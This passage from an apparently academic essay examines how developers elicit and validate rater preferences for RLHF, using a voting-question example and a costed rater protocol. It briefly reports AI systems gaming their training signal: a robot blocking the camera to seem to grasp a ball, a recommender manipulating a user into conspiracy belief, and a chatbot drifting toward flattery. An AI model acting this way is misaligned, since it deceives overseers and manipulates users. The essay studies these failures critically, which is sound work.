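Reflection can still be useful. Different methods might reach the same answer on many questions, and hardly any sensible method would make her prefer the rambling answer about the president in 2006. A developer could settle for a small improvement by giving raters an hour and the relevant facts, then asking whether they trust their new answer more than their old one. But the developer would be giving up the claim that reflection has a single endpoint, and somebody would have to decide how much reflection is enough.

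### What no framing can overturn

When people's choices are inconsistent, economists have a similar problem judging whether a policy makes those people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose relying on choices directly, without asking what lies behind them. On their definition, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, they think economists should accept the ambiguity. Bernheim grants that thinking of welfare as well-being is intuitively appealing, but argues that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties.

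This criterion can never rank replies in a circle. Suppose a rater never picked B when A was available, never picked C when B was available, and never picked A when C was available. If she were shown all three replies, she couldn't pick any of them. Since she would pick something, at least one of the three statements must be false. Choices between pairs can form a circle, however, so a developer using the criterion would sometimes have to show raters three or more replies at once.

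Bernheim and Rangel also need to say which changes in the setting should make no difference, which they call ancillary conditions. To identify them, they suggest imagining that someone else chooses on the person's behalf. If a planner has to give her a red car or a green one, the colour matters just as much as if she were choosing herself, so it is a feature of the car. When she chooses, or what number she saw beforehand, is a fact about how she chooses, so it is ancillary. By this test, the length of a reply is a feature of the reply, and its position on the rater's screen is ancillary.

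The wording of the prompt is harder to classify. A user who words her question plainly, as in "Should everyone have to vote?", may want a plainer answer. If so, the reply should suit the wording, and a rater whose choices depend on the wording isn't being inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts will classify such cases differently.

If the wording is ancillary, the criterion doesn't rank the neutral reply against the committed one, because the rater sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. But if she never picks a bare "yes" when one of these longer replies is available, the chatbot shouldn't give the bare "yes" but may give either of the others.

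The main problem is that very little may pass such a strict test. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if researchers included every conceivable setting, people's choices might be too inconsistent to offer any guidance. They therefore allow researchers to leave out some settings, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person. That gives researchers much the same power as choosing the range for an average. But researchers must justify leaving a setting out, and others can dispute their justification. The criterion is also close to the standard one when inconsistencies are minor.

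Labels also pose a problem for Bernheim and Rangel's framework, because one misclick is enough to stop a choice from counting as "unambiguous". The framework is based on which options a person is willing to choose, not how often she chooses each. A developer who has only clicks could require a reply to win at least 95% of the time in every setting, but this treats the other 5% as error, which brings back Christiano's problem on a smaller scale.

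### A goal that somebody writes down

On the views so far, the goal depends on what the rater chooses or would choose. A developer could instead write down what makes a reply good and ask raters to apply that standard. People then decide on the goal and don't have to discover it in the rater.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works much like this. Developers typically ask raters how well a reply follows the instructions, or whether it is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy reading it. A rater can mark a dull reply as the better one, just as a driving examiner can pass a candidate she wouldn't want to ride with. On this account, the rater's labels help a model learn the standard, and it is a mistake to describe training as recovering a reward function from her head.

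A written standard could settle the voting example. If it tells the chatbot to present the main arguments on disputed political questions without taking a side, the neutral reply is correct for both wordings, and the rater's 75% and 40% measure only how well she applied the rule. If it asks for direct answers with reasons, the committed reply is correct. Under either standard, raters can be wrong even when they all agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, models trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm.

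Somebody still has to interpret the standard. A rater may have to decide, for example, whether a balanced reply should give both sides equal space when most experts favour one. If she has never thought about this, she may construct her answer on the spot, just as she might construct a preference. Having an AI model interpret the standard doesn't remove the problem. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even strong models struggled to reproduce human judgements on subtle moral questions. Newer models may do better, but matching human judgements isn't enough where people have no settled judgement to match.

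An unclear standard is at least easier to fix than an unclear preference. When raters disagree about what "balanced" means, the developer can add a rule about how much space to give each side. There is then a correct answer, though the rule itself may not be a good one.

### What the job requires

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the standards for an AI system should depend on its role. For a general-purpose chatbot, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It also respects other people and may refuse to help harm them.

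A general-purpose assistant should therefore probably give the neutral reply about compulsory voting unless the user asks for an argument, while a program for practising debates should give the committed one. The same labels from one rater could be compatible with both, because her preferences don't determine the AI's role.

A written standard can also be wrong for its role, even if raters apply it perfectly. A developer who copied a neutrality rule from a general assistant into a debating program would have a reason to change it. The role can also justify overriding what users like. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, most people say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. They may be right, but society might still want to give copyright holders a veto.

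A sceptic could say that the same problem remains, because people's views of what a good assistant does may be no more settled than their views of which reply is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate the norm, and that different systems can follow different norms. They don't claim that the norm already exists. This answer seems fair, because a negotiation can produce agreement on points about which nobody had a firm view beforehand, but the negotiators would still have the hard work of reaching that agreement.

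Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant must still learn what each user wants, which they treat as separate from learning how to help. It therefore still matters whether a particular user has a stable preference for short replies, but training as a whole no longer depends on the answer. A reader commenting on Christiano's essay suggests that when a preference is undefined or very uncertain, the system should protect the person's ability to act for herself, even if this sometimes satisfies her preferences less well.

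### When the chatbot changes the rater

A chatbot may also change the preferences that its developer is trying to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both her earlier wishes and her current ones.

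It gets worse if the assistant can influence which wishes she has. In another of their examples, a system repeatedly chooses between showing Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, and doing nothing, which turns him back. Before he believes, he rates being shown the theories at −100. Once he believes, he rates it at +100. Suppose the developer scores each step by Bob's opinion at that step, and doing nothing scores 0. If the system shows him the theories at all of H steps, the total is

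−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is positive for anything longer than two steps, so the system will turn Bob into a believer even though he didn't want it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this kind of scoring, because they count clicks as they happen.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial opinion avoids this, but if he starts out believing conspiracy theories, the system will show them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and think that training on a fixed reward model can have the same effect. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns.

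The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems desirable, such as a system introducing Bob to difficult music that he comes to love. They compared eight ways of defining the goal when preferences change, and found that all of them either risk undesirable influence or are so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

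Suppose a user picks the neutral reply 75% of the time at first, but only 40% of the time after a year of committed replies. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should then follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of these. They think the answer depends on whether the change is arbitrary, such as one caused by tiredness, or reflects new values.

A developer who aims at the latent score has to say which year's score she means. Using the current score rewards the chatbot for influencing its users, while using an old one commits her to that score even if users' preferences have since changed. If she aims at an average, the year becomes another setting to weight, and she would need to fix the weights in advance so that the chatbot couldn't improve its score by changing its users.

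Considered judgement helps if the user simply learned something during the year. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that values can also change by drift or by choice, and then the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. The chatbot may have supplied much of the information she reflects on.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who chooses differently at different times. Some people would trust the choice she makes in advance because it is less impulsive, and others would trust the choice she makes in the moment because she fully appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can keep both choices, but then it ranks neither reply above the other. To exclude her later choices on the grounds that the chatbot manipulated her, we need a definition of manipulation.

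A written standard doesn't change when users do, and it can forbid manipulation outright. However, the people who write and apply it probably use chatbots too. The ideal of a good assistant also excludes manipulation, but it leaves people free to change their values by exploring, reflecting or even drifting. But it is often unclear which influences are legitimate. For example, a chatbot that always answers in the same style will shift some people's tastes even if its developer didn't intend it.

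### Which goals need a preference

The table applies each goal to the labels the rater gave before any such change. It treats the two wordings as the same question and assumes that she never picks the bare "yes".

| Goal | Which reply about voting | If she had no latent preference |
|---|---|---|
| Latent score | Neutral if the first wording is unbiased, committed if the second is | There is nothing to aim at |
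| Average over chosen settings | Neutral, unless the second wording makes up more than 71% of the range | The average still exists |
| Considered judgement | The one she would settle on, if every reasonable way of reflecting led to it | Reflection might still produce a stable answer |
| What survives every framing | Either, but not the bare "yes" | Some rankings may survive, or none |
| Written standard | Whichever one the standard requires | The standard still applies |
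| Norm for the role | Neutral for a general assistant, committed for debating practice | The norm still applies |

Only the latent score requires the fixed-preference view. A written standard or a norm for the role can be the true goal even if raters have no latent preference, because neither depends on what the rater wants for herself.

People who hold either view can use the rater's average, her considered judgement and what survives every framing, but they will use them differently. On the fixed-preference view, they can treat all three as evidence about the latent score. If the rater's average favours the neutral reply and her considered judgement favours the committed one, at least one of them must then be misleading. On the no-fact view, both can be correct, because they are answers to different questions. The developer then has to choose between them, and can't justify the choice by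 saying it is closer to what the rater wanted all along.

One set of labels may reflect several goals. A rater may follow a written rule when judging political content and her own taste when judging tone. If the developer doesn't record which she used for each label, a reward model will learn from both kinds of label as though they measured the same thing.

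## How to tell whether elicitation succeeded or failed

A developer who has chosen a goal for her labels still has to check whether the labels serve it. The criterion for success depends on whether raters had a preference before she asked.

### When there was a preference to find

On the fixed-preference view, elicitation succeeds if it closely estimates what the rater already wanted, and fails otherwise. Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* mentions a clear failure. People training a robot wanted it to pick up a ball, but their feedback rewarded it for seeming to, so it learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball.

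Most failures are hard to spot because nobody can observe the preference directly. One indirect sign of success is that the estimate stops changing much as labels accumulate. A stable estimate rules out having too few labels, but not an error that raters share, such as choosing the longer reply when they are hurried.

Agreement between independent methods is better evidence. Suppose a rater gives her usual answer 80% of the time when she compares two replies and 75% of the time when she scores them separately. If both methods reflect the same preference and their errors are unrelated, they should agree this often:

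0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

Agreement of 65% between the two methods would be as good as the developer could expect, while 50% would suggest that the methods measure different things. But if hurried raters favour long replies under both methods, that shared bias will make the results agree even if neither method measures a stable preference.

The developer can also check whether labels predict later choices, for example by giving the rater both chatbots and seeing which one she still uses a month later. Ghafouri and colleagues list this as one sign of a genuine preference, along with stability over time, stability across equivalent wordings, and a sensible fit with the person's related attitudes. None of these signs is conclusive, since a preference the rater made up on the spot could become a habit and then predict her choices well.

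### When there was nothing to find

On the no-fact view, raters had no preference before elicitation, so the developer can't misidentify one. Elicitation can still go well or badly. It goes well when the result is stable under a procedure she has described, raters endorse the result on reflection, and she marks the questions that remain open.

Results can easily meet these standards and still be weak evidence of a stable preference. Answers may be stable only because the question was always worded the same way. Raters may also endorse whatever the developer shows them, as some of the 92% who agreed with their old descriptions of an ideal chatbot may have done. The procedure should therefore test several reasonable wordings and show raters an alternative they could endorse instead.

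Marking a question as open is hard because a reward model gives every response a score. If the developer removes an unsettled pair from the data, the model will still score both replies by extrapolating from other pairs, and it will probably score one higher. If she records a tie, she trains the model to treat the replies as equally good, even though that question is still open. She needs to keep a separate record of open questions and decide how the chatbot should handle them, such as by following a written rule or asking the user.

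On this view, elicitation fails when an effect of the procedure is presented as a value. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. A shop that recorded these choices correctly would still be wrong to conclude that its customers valued something about that pair. A developer would make the same mistake if she asked only "Should voting be compulsory?", found that raters chose the neutral reply 75% of the time, and reported that they valued neutrality. With the other wording, they chose it 40% of the time.

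### Why accuracy can't decide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, meaning its accuracy on labels that they kept out of its training data.

A rater who sometimes disagrees with herself limits how high this can go. Suppose she gives her usual answer with probability p on every pair. Her self-agreement, s, is then p² + (1 − p)², which rearranges to

2s − 1 = (2p − 1)²

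The best any model can do is predict her usual answer every time, and it will be right with probability p. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

p = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

If a rater's self-agreement is 0.625, a reward model can reach 75% accuracy in predicting her labels. It can do this whether she slightly prefers the neutral reply or has no ranking at all, since her labels are the same either way.

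The formula assumes that all the pairs are alike, and when they differ it can only overstate the ceiling. If a rater always gives the same answer on half the pairs and answers the rest at random, her average self-agreement is 75%. The formula then gives a ceiling of about 85%, but the true ceiling is 75%, because no model can predict the random answers better than chance.

It also assumes that the model's input identifies the rater. If three-quarters of raters always choose the neutral reply and the rest never do, each rater is perfectly predictable, but a model without that information will be right only 75% of the time. A developer who sees 75% accuracy therefore needs repeated labels to know whether to improve the model or give it information about the rater.

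Held-out labels also share the faults of the labels used in training. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. A model that predicted the faulty labels well would also have scored well on held-out labels with the same fault. Wu's statistical tests detected labels he had deliberately swapped, even when he swapped only 10% of them, but the tests required either training several models or having a set of labels already known to be clean. On the no-fact view, it isn't obvious what a clean label would be for an unsettled question.

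### When more than one answer is acceptable

Some labels vary because the rater thinks either answer is fine but can choose only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the rater lacks context or because the instructions use a vague word such as "toxic". They compare forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer, with response sets, in which she marks every answer she thinks is reasonable.

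Suppose 100 raters have to say which of the two replies about voting is acceptable, and 75 pick the neutral one. Any of these groups would produce that result:

| Accept only the neutral reply | Accept only the committed reply | Accept both | How those who accept both choose when forced | Total who accept the committed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 0 | – | 25 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | Half pick the neutral reply | 50 |
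| 0 | 0 | 100 | Three-quarters pick the neutral reply | 100 |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, a developer can't tell from forced choices which group it has unless the task specifies what raters should do when several answers are reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a "Maybe" option would be enough if the instructions told raters to use it whenever both answers were reasonable.

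Guerdan and colleagues apply this to choosing an AI judge to replace human raters. Developers typically choose the judge that best matches people's forced choices. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and 9 language models, they report that this method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

The method goes wrong when people and judges have similar views of what is acceptable but choose differently when forced. In a task on the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that judges who gave the negative answer under forced choice would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge. In a toxicity task in an earlier version of the paper, the best of eight judges came seventh when ranked by forced choices.

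However, the researchers never collected response sets from people. They took people's forced choices and assumed various rates at which someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had found in the AI judges. The 31% therefore shows how much damage forced choice could do, and the real damage depends on how often people think both answers are reasonable. A partial remedy might require little extra data, because in the simulations, having both forced choices and response sets for only 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

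A response set can reveal a stable judgement that forced choices hide. For example, a rater might always find both replies about voting acceptable but pick different ones when forced to choose. She might still like one better, though, so asking what is acceptable can't fully replace asking what she prefers. Her response set could also change with the wording, just as a choice could.

Response sets also leave more decisions to the people who use the labels. A moderator can remove anything that is toxic on some reasonable interpretation, while someone running a looser forum can keep the doubtful cases. With forced choices, each rater has already settled those cases in her own way.

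### Over-optimization without a true goal

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* quotes the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model is a measure that becomes a target in training. Gao and colleagues could tell when they had optimized one too much because the gold score started to fall. With real people there is no gold score, and on the no-fact view there may be nothing for one to represent.

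Steiner tries to explain what over-optimization means in that case. In the usual picture, which he calls Absolute Goodhart, people have True Values, an AI system learns an imperfect copy of them, and strong optimization makes the difference matter. He objects that people are physical systems, so anyone inferring their preferences must first choose how to model them, and several ways of doing so may fit the facts equally well. He therefore proposes Relative Goodhart, in which we compare inferred values only with other inferred values.

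Suppose a chatbot developer trains one reward model on users' immediate ratings, another on their ratings a week later, and a third on a written standard. The three models give mostly similar scores to ordinary replies, but as the chatbot becomes more flattering, the first model's scores rise and the other two models' scores fall. Under Absolute Goodhart, the developer has to know which model's scores are right before she can call this a failure, but under Relative Goodhart, the widening gap between the scores is the warning sign, and she should be cautious about training further toward flattery.

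Steiner also thinks an AI system behaves badly if it interprets people in ways they would object to, settles conflicts between interpretations in ways they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to model people as having preferences. He accepts that this is circular, since what people would object to is itself a preference that someone has to infer. He says that on easy problems his account looks just like the usual one.

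Steiner's case against True Values depends on the premise that even the exact state of his brain might leave room for different conclusions about what he wants. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which was only about behaviour. If the premise is true, it is hard to see what fact a latent score would measure. But Steiner doesn't prove it, and a defender of fixed preferences can reply that when several models fit the evidence, we may just not know which is right.

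The practical advice seems sound even without the premise. If reward models from three reasonable procedures disagree, the developer shouldn't train hard on just one of them.

Agreement is less reassuring, since all three models might have learned to favor long replies. On the fixed-preference view, that would be an error even if nobody noticed. On Steiner's view, it's harder to explain why it would be an error unless some other reasonable model of what people want disagreed. A reader of his essay also points out that sometimes every option is unlike anything in the past. A developer then can't limit herself to options on which the models agree, and Steiner's approach gives her less guidance.

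### Letting raters talk it over

When raters disagree, a developer could ask them to discuss the question. This should help most when one of them has missed a fact the others know. It might also reveal that two raters understand the instructions differently, which the developer can fix. Wu recommends deliberative procedures in which raters state their criteria before they choose, but his experiments don't test any.

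Raters may also agree after a discussion because they defer to the most confident speaker or want to go home. In Ariely and colleagues' auctions, bids converged within each group but not between groups that had started from different anchors, and discussion could easily have the same effect. A developer should split raters into several groups that can't hear one another. If every group reaches the same answer, the reasons probably persuaded people. If each group agrees on a different answer, the discussions produced the answers, and a developer who ran only one group would miss this.

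If a disagreement persists after everyone has the same facts and understands the question in the same way, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain it. But the raters still may not have stable values that conflict. One rater may be defending a conviction, while another is torn and is used to arguing for the side she picked first. To find out, the developer would have to ask each rater again in private, perhaps a week later. Those who give the same answer have at least a stable position, though some may be repeating what they said in front of the group.

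### A protocol for twenty questions

Suppose a developer wants to know which of 20 questions she can safely use for training. Each question comes with two replies, and she hires 30 raters. She then does the following:

1. **Repeat.** Every rater judges all 20 pairs in each of eight sessions, several days apart.
2. **Reword.** Each question has two versions that mean much the same thing, and each version appears in four of the sessions.
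3. **Reorder.** Each reply appears on the left in two of those four sessions and on the right in the other two.
4. **Allow "no preference".** Raters can say that they don't prefer either reply.
5. **Reflect.** In a final session, raters see both wordings and the relevant facts, spend ten minutes on each pair, and answer once more.

In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores after minimal changes in wording. They also report that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know".

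Four of the 20 questions might produce these invented results. The percentages for the first reply leave out answers of "no preference".

| Pair of replies | First reply chosen, wording 1 | First reply chosen, wording 2 | "No preference" | Raters who chose one reply at least 7 times in 8 | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or rambling answer about the president | 98% | 97% | 0% | 29 of 30 | 30 clear |
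| Neutral or committed reply about voting | 75% | 40% | 5% | 2 of 30 | 13 neutral, 11 committed, 6 no preference |
| Two friendly greetings | 51% | 49% | 85% | 0 of 30 | 28 no preference, 1 for each |
| Short or full explanation of inflation | 60% | 60% | 2% | 27 of 30 | 17 short, 12 full, 1 no preference |

The question about the president is settled, and the developer can train on its labels. Raters show no preference between the greetings, so she can leave them out.

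The raters' answers to the question about voting depend on its wording, and reflection didn't settle the question. She should mark it as open and, if the chatbot needs a policy, write one and say that it is hers. If 27 raters had chosen the neutral reply after reflection, she could have trained on that answer as a considered judgement, but she still shouldn't have claimed that the raters had held it all along.

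Nearly every rater has a steady preference about how long an explanation of inflation should be, but these preferences differ. Averaging them would produce a mild preference for short explanations, which few raters have. The developer could instead train the chatbot to ask how much detail a user wants. If raters' choice between two other responses depended on which side of the screen each was on, she would attribute that to the layout and average over the two orders.

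This protocol uses only what raters do, unlike the classification by Ghafouri and colleagues, so a greeting counts as settled if people consistently prefer one.

### Its cost and its mistakes

If each ordinary judgement takes two minutes, a rater spends 5 hours and 20 minutes on the eight sessions and another 3 hours and 20 minutes on reflection. For 30 raters, the protocol takes 260 hours, which is 13 times the 20 hours needed to collect one label per rater for each pair.

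No developer will do this for every pair in a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, and say that nobody yet knows how little testing would be enough. Hiring only consistent people would be cheaper, but they found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency. The developer could test a sample of each type of question and assume that the rest are similar, but a single type, such as political questions, can cover topics as different as tax and abortion.

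Eight answers are also too few to classify individual raters reliably. If a stable preference means choosing the same reply at least seven times in eight, someone who tosses a coin each time will meet that threshold about 7% of the time, so about two coin-tossers in 30 would appear to have a stable preference. Someone who prefers one reply and picks it 75% of the time will meet it only 37% of the time. With 20 sessions and a threshold of 15, about 4% of coin-tossers and 62% of people with that preference would meet it. But by the last session raters would be seeing the same pair for the twentieth time, and many would remember their earlier answers.

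Raters may choose "no preference" because they have none, but a tired rater can also choose it to avoid reading. Raters' answers after reflection may depend on which facts they see and in what order. The developer also chose both wordings of the question, so answers that agree across those two may still change under a third.

The protocol can also miss a misunderstanding if each rater applies it consistently. Suppose the instructions ask which explanation of inflation is more helpful. Seventeen raters may take "helpful" to mean quick to use, and twelve may take it to mean informative. Both groups would answer consistently in every session, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and suggest checking statistically whether different groups of raters respond differently to particular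 items. The developer could also ask separately which explanation is quicker to use and which is more informative. If everyone then agreed on both, much of the original disagreement would have been about what "helpful" meant.

Failed elicitation is harder to detect when raters all choose the same reply for different reasons. One may choose the neutral reply about voting because it is balanced, and another because it is longer. They will seem to agree until the developer shows them a reply that is balanced but short.
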